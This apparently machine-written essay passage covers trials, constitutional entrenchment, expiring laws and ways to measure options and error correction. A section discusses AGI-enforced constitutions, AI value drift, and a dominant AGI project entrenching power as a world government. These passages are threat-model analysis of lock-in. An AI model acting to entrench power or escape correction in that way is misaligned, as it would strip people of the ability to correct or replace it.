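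Even a small share of an enormous loss can also be too much. Suppose the plan is still worth +100 if it is good, but the bad outcome is much worse than −80. A trial that incurs a tenth of that loss is worth running only if the bad outcome is no worse than −900. If it is worse than that, the society should reject both the plan and the trial, even though the trial would reveal whether the plan is good and everyone would act on the result.

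An experiment that could kill everyone may have no smaller version that risks only a tenth of the population. Surviving such an experiment several times would not prove it safe. For these risks, people have to rely on theory, computer models and evidence from less dangerous cases, even though these are imperfect.

### Conditions for taking the step

An irreversible step can help correct errors if people need what they would learn from it and couldn't learn it nearly as well from a reversible one. It should be the smallest step from which they can learn about the whole plan, and they must be able to bear the loss if it fails and still be able to stop. In the example, the response probability multiplied by the share of the plan still undecided has to exceed one eighth, or the society would do better to commit at once. A society that rarely acts on bad results should usually not try a plan that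 is a bad bet from the start.

The islanders of Holm could meet these conditions. Before drilling, they could write down how much water would justify a second well, as Popper's careful reformer would, and have hydrologists with no stake in the drilling company measure the flow. If the well were dry, they would have lost only a tenth of the pasture.

The conditions are hardest to meet when the trial changes the institutions that would judge it. Suppose Veld's government proposed to forbid criticism of its farm policy in one district for a year, to see whether harvests improved. The ban would be small, and the government could lift it at any time. But the district's newspapers could not report any harm it did, so the minister might hear no complaints by the end of the year even if the ban had been harmful.

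## Should the institutions that correct mistakes be made permanent?

Veld's newspapers would be safer if no government could ban criticism, even for a year and in a single district. A constitution can *entrench* such a rule, making it harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. But people should expect to make mistakes in their constitution too, and later citizens would have trouble repairing an entrenched rule that was badly written.

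MacAskill calls the global version of this problem the *lock-in paradox*. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he hopes for a world where people explore many moral views before settling on any. He doubts that such a world would last without rules, because the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the rest. In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he concludes that people have to make a few institutions and ideas permanent to keep values as a whole from becoming fixed. His suggestions include free speech, and international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

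Popper faced a similar problem in *The Open Society*. If a society tolerates everyone, the intolerant may destroy it. He thought people should normally answer intolerant views with argument, but claimed a right to suppress them by force if their followers refused to argue and turned to violence.

A Happier World, which makes videos about MacAskill's book, would lock in reason, reflection and empathy, and accepts the paradox. The proposal is easy to accept because hardly anyone opposes empathy. A parliament cannot entrench empathy, though, and people disagree about the things it can entrench, such as a court, an election date or a ban on censorship. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schliesser complains that MacAskill shows little interest in institutions. He argues that anyone who fears rigid values should ask which practices and institutions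 prevent empire and keep cultures diverse.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison, a main drafter of the new United States Constitution, that the earth belongs to the living and that no generation may bind the next. To work out how long a generation's authority lasts, he used mortality tables to calculate that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) quotes his statement that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

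Jefferson expected the reply that later generations could simply repeal laws they disliked. He thought repeal was not as good as expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation all obstruct repeal, whereas an expiring law lapses unless somebody acts to keep it. In the terms of the earlier examples, he expected a low response probability and changed the default to allow for it.

Madison answered in February 1790. He feared that a government that had to start afresh every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, that each revision would stir up factions, and that the country might have no government at all between one constitution and the next. He thought property would lose value as each expiry date approached, since nobody could be sure of keeping it. Madison also pointed out that generations inherit benefits along with burdens. The debts of the War of Independence,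 for example, had paid for a freedom that later Americans would enjoy.

Madison's worry about property applies to courts and newspapers too. A judge whose court may cease to exist next year has a reason to please whoever will decide whether it continues. His point about respect is harder to assess, because reverence for an old constitution can protect it during a panic but also discourages people from pointing out its faults. Deutsch's traditions of criticism, by contrast, last because people keep testing them.

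### Binding oneself and binding others

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) to explain how a rational person who expects to be weak later can gain by giving up an option now. A nation might similarly ban censorship in calm times because its citizens expect to want it when they are frightened.

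In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more sceptical of comparing constitutions to self-binding. People who write constitutions often bind others, such as rival parties or later generations. He quoted the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also observed that countries tend to write constitutions during crises, so the people writing them may be less calm than the people they bind.

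The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended inherited rules in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He compared a constitution with grammar, which lets people understand each other by restricting how they put words together. Without a settled procedure, Holm's islanders would have to agree every week on who may speak and how to count votes, and they would seldom get to the water. Holmes made a similar case for protecting the opposition, because a majority that silences its critics loses the people who could point out its mistakes.

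This is a good answer to Jefferson's claim that inherited rules merely burden the living, but a weaker argument for rules that nobody can change, since grammar works well even though speakers keep altering it.

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that a constitutional rule, unlike the rope that tied Ulysses to the mast, restrains a government only as judges interpret it, and that judges disagree about its meaning just as other citizens do.

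### Two clauses that nobody may amend

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was written to prevent a repetition of 1933. In March of that year the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act got the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment, but only after the police had arrested many Communist deputies and driven others into hiding.

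Article 79(3) of the Basic Law therefore forbids some amendments, however large the majority. The forbidden amendments include any that would affect the division of the country into states, or the basic principles of Articles 1 and 20, such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Most of these limits are very general, and Parliament can still change the voting system by ordinary law, so Germans who agreed with Popper about proportional representation could abolish it. Germans could even replace the whole constitution, because Article 146 provides for the Basic Law to end when the German people freely adopt another.

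General wording leaves a lot to the judges. In 1968 parliament amended the constitution to let officials tap telephones without telling the people concerned, and to let a body appointed by parliament review the taps in place of a court. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, but three judges dissented because they thought it violated Article 79(3). The article's contribution to German democracy is also hard to measure. No postwar government has attempted anything like the Enabling Act, but growing prosperity and democratic allies also helped keep West Germany stable.

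Honduras entrenched a much more specific rule. Its 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, and made this ban unamendable. Under Article 239, an official who even proposed changing the ban would immediately lose his post and could hold no public office for ten years. The aim was to stop presidents from staying in power indefinitely, which would be a reasonable application of Popper's test.

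In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of the Honduran Supreme Court set aside the ban on presidential re-election. A former president and a group of legislators from the ruling party had asked it to, and the judges held that the ban violated rights to free expression and political participation. In December 2012, Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges. Hernández was president of Honduras by the time of the 2015 ruling, and he won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

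The judges had a point about free expression, because punishing people for proposing an amendment is an attack on criticism, even when the punishment protects a good rule. But they could have struck out the punishment and kept the term limit. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that presidents have no human right to unlimited re-election. Honduras had made the term limit legally impossible to amend, but had left its interpretation to judges whom Congress could replace.

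### How long do constitutions last?

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied more than 900 constitutions, adopted between 1789 and 2005 in over 200 present and former states, for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years, the lifespan Jefferson proposed for them. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, only about 1 constitution in 38 would last a century. An unamendable clause usually lapses with its constitution unless the drafters of the next one copy it.

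Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups had taken part in adopting them, and if they were more detailed. Flexibility probably helps because people who can fix one bad article don't have to replace the whole document. But the evidence is correlational, and flexibility is hard to measure. Ginsburg and Melton reported in 2015 that a country's habits of amendment were a better predictor of how often it would amend its constitution than the formal difficulty of doing so. A constitution that is hard to amend on paper may still be amended often in a country used to changing it.

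A constitution's survival is also an imperfect sign that a country is correcting its mistakes. A constitution may last because the government ignores it, and a country may replace one because people have noticed what was wrong with it.

An example with invented numbers shows what permanence would have to achieve. Suppose Holm wants to protect its weekly public debate for a century. If a simple majority can abolish the protection, hostile governments have a 10% chance of doing so in each 20-year period. If abolition takes a two-thirds vote both before and after an election, the chance is 1%. If the rule is permanent and everyone obeys it, the chance is zero. But the rule may be badly written. Later islanders will always fix a flaw if a simple majority is enough, 70% of the time if they need the two votes, and never if the rule is permanent.

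| How the islanders can change the rule | Chance that it survives a century | Chance that it survives without a flaw, if 40% of such rules start with one | The same, if 5% start with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Two-thirds vote before and after an election | 95% | 84% | 94% |
| Never | 100% | 60% | 95% |

Permanence is better than the two-thirds rule only if the chance of a flaw is below about 7%, and a fallibilist would rarely be that confident about a new institution. If officials found a way around the permanent rule in 1% of periods, permanence would protect the institution no better than the two-thirds rule and would make it harder to repair, so permanence would be worse whatever the chance of a flaw.

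### Commitments that expire

MacAskill's more recent advice is closer to Jefferson's. He proposes that any major new law or institution should end after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. He wants this because he thinks *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual task as well as a person, could make commitments last indefinitely. Twenty years may be too long if AI speeds up social change, so the period could also end after computers had done a certain amount of work. He thinks temporary rules are especially suitable for questions nobody yet knows the right answer to, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space. He presents all of this as an idea for further research.

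MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), he and Rose Hadshar describe how the United States, which had the best satellite technology, wanted a quick agreement to secure a victory in the space race. Its allies expected to catch up and did not want permanent American control. In 1964 they all signed interim agreements that favoured the United States but required it to convene talks on definitive ones.

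Votes in Intelsat at first depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could reduce that share, but never below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least some European countries had to agree. On certain matters, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block these decisions indefinitely. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

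The talks began that year. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, governments agreed on a text in 1971, and the new terms took effect in 1973.

| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreements (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| **American votes** | 60.1% at the start, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the United States used the system |
| **Management** | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
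| **Separate regional systems** | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

The United States, the most powerful member, gave up control on schedule or close to it. But the interim terms stayed in force for four years after the talks began, and the United States kept its majority throughout. American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible so that they would keep that majority. Intelsat therefore shows that a duty to renegotiate can work, but it is weaker evidence about rules that end automatically.

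### Who controls the renewal?

The United States could accept a weaker position in Intelsat later on partly because it cared most about the early decisions. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a country expecting its AI lead to grow might refuse such a bargain. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill still bases his best guess at a design on Intelsat, and tries to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

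*Thoughts on AGI and world government* also recommends an interim, time-limited arrangement, and it discusses as a serious possibility that the first AGI project would grow into a world government. Such a project might be stronger than everyone entitled to end it when its mandate came up for renewal.

England handled a smaller version of this problem better. From 1689 the king could keep a standing army in peacetime only with Parliament's consent, and Parliament usually passed the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time. The king wanted the army and Parliament feared it, so the power to renew the law belonged to people who had a reason to refuse.

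Hitler's Enabling Act also had an expiry date, 1 April 1937. By then his party was the only legal one, and parliament renewed the act in 1937 and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943. The expiry date gave Germans no protection because Hitler controlled the parliament that could have ended the act.

Expiry dates may also weaken rules that protect people from a government. In 1965 the United States Congress required certain states and counties, mostly places with a record of keeping Black citizens from voting, to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress set a limit of five years, then renewed the requirement in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The last renewal passed almost unanimously, but it still chose the places by a formula based on figures from the 1960s and 1970s. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date, which made the requirement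 ineffective. Congress had extended the rule without re-examining an essential part of it. If Congress had failed to renew the law in 1970, the protection would have ended then.

An expiry date is most useful for powers that a government wants to keep, provided that someone else decides whether to renew them. It is usually a bad idea for laws that protect critics, because a hostile government could end the protection by doing nothing. Jefferson wanted every law to expire, including the laws that allowed people to argue about the others.

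### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Hitler's use of a temporary power to obtain a longer one is a small historical example of what MacAskill fears from a world government. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Leaders could reach it before anyone had the technology to hold power permanently.

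Leaders can hold power much longer if their terms keep doubling in length. Suppose they face a 10% chance of losing power at the end of each term. They then have a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, which last a century if every term is ten years, but 10,230 years if the first is ten years and each later term is twice as long as the one before. If the leaders also get better at keeping power, so that the risk halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it. These figures are invented, and real rulers may become careless or quarrel among themselves, so their risk may not fall.

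In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why lock-in would be easier to begin gradually than all at once. Leaders would not need all the resources and technology at the outset, and they could decide later what they wanted to preserve. People with good intentions could also make society stable in a few respects, become surer of their values over hundreds of years, and gradually become unlikely to change them, perhaps without anyone deciding at any particular time to settle the future.

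The institutions people lock in to prevent something worse may be the first step towards it, which complicates the lock-in paradox. MacAskill himself imagines the whole world committing to a few minimal moral norms that then lead to a much fuller lock-in. A sensible precaution is to require outsiders' consent whenever an institution seeks a longer term or wider powers. That would have made little difference in Germany in 1937, because no independent body was left to refuse.

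### A constitution enforced by AI

Honduran politicians got round an entrenched rule by changing the judges. MacAskill describes a system in which that would be impossible. A dominant government or alliance would train an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government or alliance would then build its military and police robots to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in a dispute. Copies of the AGI in many places would guard against accidents. Officials could restart the first version and ask it whether later versions had kept to the original aim. He compares this with calling up the ghosts of Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify how the other had built its machines.

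No such system exists. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make one feasible and say much less about whether anyone would build it. They are confident that such a system could preserve information and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same aims while learning about a changing world.

Digital error correction, the method for preserving information, differs greatly from the social kind. In its simplest form, a computer stores several copies of the same data and uses the version that most of them agree on. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of damage at a given point, three copies give a wrong majority there about 3 times in 10,000, and five copies about once in 100,000. The method restores the original data, so if a constitution contained a moral mistake, it would preserve the mistake as reliably as the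 rest of the text.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that such an institution could be less rigid if it were stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. No president could dismiss an AGI built on this plan, which might stop soldiers from closing a parliament or police from arresting an editor, and leave every other question to the citizens.

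The protector would still have to know what counts as criticism. In 1798, seven years after the First Amendment guaranteed Americans a free press, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. Supporters of the law argued that press freedom meant only that people could publish without permission. Others, including Madison, thought the law destroyed press freedom. An AGI that had learned the supporters' reading would have let the government keep jailing editors for centuries. The law had an expiry date and lapsed in 1801, and Americans later regarded it as a mistake.

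Restarting the original version would not help, because people also change their minds for good reasons. In 1791 Madison argued that Congress had no constitutional power to charter a national bank. In 1816, as president, he signed a bill chartering one, having accepted that years of practice had settled the question. The Madison of 1791 would have objected that signing it violated the Constitution.

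Finnveden and colleagues ask how an institution could distinguish an AI whose values have drifted from one that has responded properly to new information, and answer that this depends on the original goal. Their proposed tests include letting a less informed version of the AI question a more informed one, and giving several copies the same arguments in different orders to see whether they reach the same verdict. An institution using these tests could catch some failures, but it could also reject an AI that had learned something its predecessor could not appreciate. A sufficiently cautious institution might stop philosophical inquiry altogether, which could keep even incoherent values stable. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would choose this.

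The AGI could refer questions of meaning to human courts. Citizens could then correct a bad reading, but a government that captured the courts could have the AGI enforce its own. Having the AGI keep to the original reading would prevent such capture, but would also prevent anyone from correcting that reading. A slow procedure involving several independent bodies would reduce both risks, though the AGI would have to recognise whether the bodies were still independent. It could probably protect some narrow safeguards for a very long time, such as the rule that nobody may kill an editor. To protect criticism in general, it would have to rely on somebody's account of what criticism is, which might be wrong.

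In the Overcoming Bias review, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a central power strong enough to promote long deliberation and limit competition between nations might itself freeze everyone's values, a risk he says MacAskill's book does not consider. He also doubts that immortal software would keep its values, since firms and nations can outlive their members and still change what they pursue. If he is right, an AI-enforced constitution would be less likely to last than its designers hoped, and more dangerous than they expected if it did last.

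Under a world constitution, people also could not learn from neighbouring countries that did things differently. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

### Does it help to entrench only procedures?

A common answer to the lock-in paradox is to entrench the procedures for making decisions but not the decisions themselves. Prospect magazine's review of MacAskill's book supports a version of this, favouring broad principles that let different moral opinions compete, rather than any particular political, sexual or religious morality.

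In March 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later constitutional amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states where it existed. Too few states ratified it. If it had been ratified and obeyed, Americans could still have debated slavery and held elections, but no national majority could have acted on the outcome. In 1865 they abolished slavery through the ordinary amendment procedure.

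Procedures can also settle outcomes. The Constitution gives every state two senators, and no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. Americans who think this is unfair can say so publicly and may persuade most of the country, but the states that benefit can still refuse to give up their equal vote, so correction fails at its last step, as it does with Holm's dam. Equal representation is a procedure, but it has affected the content of American laws for more than two centuries.

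People also disagree about what belongs on the list of procedures. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* credits recent human progress to free speech, tolerance and the rule of law, and also to free markets and secure property rights. A socialist might accept the first three as conditions for a fair debate but regard free markets and property rights as one side's position in it. Schliesser makes a related complaint in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), arguing that it isn't enough to call one's values open-minded and exploratory while showing little sensitivity to people who seriously disagree about ends and means.

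Entrenching a procedure is therefore safer than entrenching an outcome only if the people who lose under the procedure can still get it changed. They need to be free to criticise it, which Article 239 in Honduras made dangerous. They also need a way to change it that its beneficiaries cannot block on their own. In the United States, small states can block any change to their equal representation in the Senate. Germany's Article 79(3) does better on both counts, since Germans may argue against it and could adopt a new constitution. Even so, the Federal Constitutional Court can ban parties that seek to abolish the democratic order, and it banned the Communist Party in 1956. Popper would have asked whether the party's members had abandoned argument for violence or had only argued for something the judges feared.

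It also matters whether a rule protects a freedom or gives authority to a particular body. Suppose that, after the poisoned wells, Veld's next government wants to make sure officials never again ignore a reading. It could make the national chemistry institute the final judge of water quality and forbid later parliaments to interfere. If the institute's only test could not detect some new poison, nobody would have the authority to overrule the institute. Alternatively, the government could entrench a rule that nobody may lose a post for publishing a measurement, and let a two-thirds vote both before and after an election amend it. That rule might also be flawed, perhaps because it protected people who invented their measurements, but other chemists could publish the evidence and voters could change the rule.

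## How can options and error correction be measured?

A government that promises to protect its options or its critics should be able to show whether it has done so. Economists who tried to measure options by listing them found that the number of options is a poor guide to what someone can do. Options still look easier to measure than error correction, because people can at least try to list them.

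### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask how to decide which of two sets of options gives a person more freedom of choice. They start from three axioms, or basic assumptions:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom. As van Hees explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, someone offered a single thing has no real choice, whatever the thing is.
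2. Two options together offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom is plausible, but together they permit only one ranking, which is by the number of options in each set. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. Under the first axiom, they are equally free. If each can also take a red car, they are still equally free under the third axiom, and repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Under the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, so under the third, three offer more than two, four more than three, and so on.

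The example also shows what is wrong with the result, because the first traveller can now choose between a train and a car, while the second can only choose the colour of the car. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting naive, and later proposed counting groups of similar options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, suggested comparing the range that the options cover. By that standard, a driver who may go at 30 or 100 kilometres an hour has more freedom than one who may go at 50, 51 or 52. Both proposals need somebody to judge which options are alike, and people who want different things will judge differently.

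A count also depends on how finely someone describes the options. If Holm's water board can set any price up to 10 crowns, it has 11 options in whole crowns and 1,001 in hundredths of a crown, although its power over the island's water is practically the same.

### A menu for someone who may change her mind

A diner who prefers steak today may still want a restaurant that also serves salad, because she doesn't know what she will feel like eating tomorrow. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, use this example to introduce an idea that the economist David Kreps made precise. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), he considers a person who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. She never prefers part of a menu to the whole menu. If adding an item doesn't improve a menu, adding it to a longer menu that contains the first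 doesn't help either. Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each menu by the formula

value of a menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste × worth of the best item to someone with that taste)

It resembles the calculation behind quasi-option value, with uncertain tastes in place of uncertain facts about a forest.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the diner will want something filling, in which case a steak is worth 10 to her and a salad 2. Otherwise she will want something light, and the steak is worth 1 and the salad 8. Spoiled fish is worth −20 either way.

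| Menu | Number of options | Value by Kreps's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Steak | 1 | 6.4 |
| Steak and salad | 2 | 9.2 |
| Steak on a white plate or a blue plate | 2 | 6.4 |
| Steak and spoiled fish | 2 | 6.4 |
| Steak on a white, blue or red plate, and spoiled fish | 4 | 6.4 |

The last menu has twice as many items as the second but is worth less, because she would never order the fish and the plates make no difference to her. Someone who agrees with Carter that freedom has value of its own might still count the fish as a small gain. But Pattanaik and Xu later wrote that even people who value freedom for its own sake would normally see no gain in adding such an option.

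Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, show that the right way to rank menus depends on the purpose of the ranking. If a diner cares only about her meal and is certain to want steak, a menu with steak and salad is worth no more to her than steak alone. If she might change her mind, or the kitchen might run out of steak, the longer menu is better. A researcher measuring only her freedom of choice would rank steak alone and salad alone as equal, even though the diner prefers steak.

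Counting options makes sense in the extreme case where a person has no idea which ones she will prefer. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, criticises counting as profoundly arbitrary, but notes that it can follow from an approach like Kreps's when every possible order of preference is equally likely. If a person knows nothing about which of 20 careers will suit her best, a set of five has a 25% chance of including the best one, and a set of ten has a 50% chance. People planning for the distant future may know almost as little about what their descendants will want, although they do know some things, such as that nobody will want poisoned water.

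Kreps's formula is hard to apply in practice because the probability that someone will want an option is hard to separate from how much the option would be worth to them. A 50% chance of wanting something worth 10 adds as much to the total as a 10% chance of wanting something worth 50. An economist who sees only which menus people choose therefore can't tell whether those people think a change of mind is likely or merely important. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) addresses this problem by letting the choice of menu depend on outside events.

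The formula also values a menu by a person's own expectations, which may be wrong. Ahn and Sarver compare the menus people choose with what they later pick from them, which can reveal tastes those people did not foresee. A society that was sure of its values would estimate that it lost nothing by closing off alternatives to them. MacAskill observes that people in every generation were sure of their utopias, which suggests that such estimates of the loss would often be too low.

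### Two people with the same choices

*Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* discusses a difference between two people that no list of options can capture. In the 2020 passage it quotes, Regina nearly always does what she has decided to do, while Willy gives in to whatever he feels like at the moment. They have the same options, so the usual measures rate them as equally free.

Kreps's formula has the same limitation, because it assumes the diner will order whatever suits her best. Suppose that when she wants something light, habit still makes her order the steak 19 times out of 20. Adding salad then raises the menu's value from 6.4 to only 6.54, instead of to 9.2. In a whole country, frightened journalists or a minister who reads only good news may have the same effect as Willy's weak will. A measure of options leaves these out, so error correction must be measured separately.

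### Collingridge's criteria

David Collingridge tried to judge decisions by both standards at once. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he considered decisions made in ignorance, when people can't list everything that might go wrong, let alone attach probabilities. He thought better forecasts would not solve this problem, and advised people to choose actions they could recover from, offering four criteria for judging them.

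| Criterion | Advice | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrigibility** | Make decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and undo cheaply | Error correction in the finding, options in the undoing |
| **Controllability** | Choose systems that people can steer quickly and cheaply when they misbehave | Mostly options, though somebody has to notice the misbehaviour |
| **Flexibility** | Keep alternatives available | Options |
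| **Insensitivity to error** | Choose plans that still work tolerably if their assumptions are wrong | Neither, but it limits the harm while a mistake lasts |

Collingridge regarded the first three as equivalent, so he saw making decisions easy to correct and keeping future options open as the same skill. That is nearly true for a decision-maker who keeps checking the results, but not for Veld, which has plenty of flexibility and goes on poisoning its wells. Someone using his criteria should therefore score separately how quickly a mistake is found and how much it costs to undo.

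His best-known idea, the *Collingridge dilemma*, explains why it is hard to do well on both. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects appear only after companies have built the technology into products and people use it widely. By then factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. People understood what cars would do to their air and cities only after they had built the cities around cars.

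The dilemma describes a tendency that people can reduce. They can learn about a technology's effects sooner by monitoring it from the start, and they can keep it easier to change by avoiding dependence on a single design. Collingridge warned that flexibility usually costs money, so a society has to decide how much to spend on flexibility and how much on finding mistakes earlier.

### Slow detection and cheap reversal

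To put that choice into numbers, suppose two societies each make two errors a decade, and each error does 10 units of harm a year until the society notices and reverses it. The first society notices errors quickly but needs a lot of resources to reverse them, while the second has kept errors easy to reverse but is slow to notice them. The totals below cover both errors from start to reversal, even if reversal comes after the decade ends.

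| | Years until noticed | Harm per error | Cost of reversing each error | Total loss from two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First society** | 3 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| **Second society** | 15 | 150 | 5 | 310 |

The second society saves 15 on each reversal but suffers 120 more harm while it waits. Even if reversal were free, it would lose 300. Cheap reversal makes up for slow detection only when

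harm per year × extra years of delay < saving on each reversal

With these delays, the second society would do better only if errors did less than 1.25 units of harm a year. If errors did 10 units a year, it would do better only if it noticed them within four and a half years or if the first society paid more than 125 for each reversal.

Detecting an error quickly doesn't help if reversing it costs more than the harm that reversal would prevent, as with Holm's dam. Suppose an error would do 400 in total harm over 40 years if nobody reversed it, and reversing it would cost 500. Even a society that noticed the error after three years would rationally leave it alone and lose the full 400.

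The example also assumes that delay and reversal cost are unrelated, while Collingridge's dilemma implies that reversal cost grows with delay. If each year of delay adds 2 to the cost of reversal, the second society pays 35 per error instead of 5 and loses 370 in total. A society that relies on cheap reversal therefore has to reverse its errors before doing so becomes expensive.

The quick society may also abandon good policies because of false alarms. If it loses 20 on the reversal and 30 in benefits each time, five false alarms a decade would more than cancel its advantage of 210.

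To apply the method to real societies, researchers would need to know when each harm began, when someone first warned of it and when the policy changed. The earlier cases show why the length of the delay alone is misleading. China's government began to respond to the famine about a year after Peng's warning, while governments took 13 years to restrict CFCs after Molina and Rowland published theirs. Far more people died during China's delay, even though it was much shorter.

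Such a record would also make societies that never notice their mistakes look better, because an error enters the record only after someone has found it. Veld's statistics would show no poisoned wells. One remedy is to track a single known mistake across many countries. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to stop selling it, did so in 2021. But poorer countries had less money to convert their refineries, so part of the gap reflects a lack of options.

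### What the V-Dem and academic freedom indices record

There are few comparable records of how long countries take to fix their mistakes, and researchers mostly measure the conditions that make correction likely. The largest such project is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its more than 4,200 scholars and other experts rate, for example, how hard a government tries to censor the media and whether the legislature would investigate unconstitutional behaviour by the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings for 2025 with those for 2015. Several of these ratings correspond roughly to the four steps of error correction.

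| Step | What the experts rate | Countries where it became substantially worse |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Freedom of academic and cultural expression | 41 |
| Reporting | Government censorship of the media | 44 |
| | Self-censorship by the media | 39 |
| Judging | Range of people consulted before decisions | 37 |
| | Reasons that leaders give for their policies | 28 |
| | Investigation of the executive by the legislature | 31 |
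| Changing the decision | Free and fair elections | 31 |

A fall in a rating counts as substantial if it is at least half a point, usually on a scale from 0 to 4, and larger than the uncertainty in the ratings could explain. On V-Dem's combined index of free expression, 44 countries got worse over the decade and 11 improved, whereas between 1990 and 2000, 5 got worse and 52 improved. For this purpose, the separate ratings are more informative than the overall verdict on whether a country is a democracy. Nord and colleagues find that the United States lost a third of its score for legislative constraints on the president in 2025 alone, while its scores for elections stayed stable. Americans could still vote out their government, but on these ratings Congress had become much less likely to find out what the government was doing.

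The Academic Freedom Index (2026) uses V-Dem's data to assess universities in more detail. It combines ratings of freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish findings, university autonomy, campus integrity, and freedom of academic and cultural expression. Over the same decade, academic freedom declined in 50 countries and improved in 9. The autonomy of American universities fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4. American courts have since blocked some of the government's measures, including a cap on research funding.

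These figures are based on expert judgements, and the counts depend on what researchers treat as a substantial decline. Both reports use the same edition of V-Dem's data, yet one counts 41 countries with a substantial decline in academic and cultural expression and the other counts 46, probably because they set different thresholds. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years in each edition, so comparisons between years should use a single edition.

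Experts can see a minister dismiss a professor more easily than they can see professors avoiding a subject. The index's report discusses critics who argue that the main threat to dissent now comes from inside universities, where a dominant liberal outlook leads conservative or unorthodox scholars to censor themselves. It responds that university autonomy and the freedom to research and teach are closely correlated across 179 countries (0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is good evidence that governments which control universities also restrict scholars, but it is a weak answer to the critics because the index defines autonomy as freedom from interference by people outside academia. A university could score full marks for autonomy while its own members punished dissent, and a comparison dominated by the gap between dictatorships and democracies can't show how often that happens.

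Neither index measures whether a country corrects its mistakes. If all of Veld's chemists were free to publish but used the same faulty test, the experts would have no reason to lower Veld's score. China's government would have scored very badly in 1961, even though it ended the famine that year.

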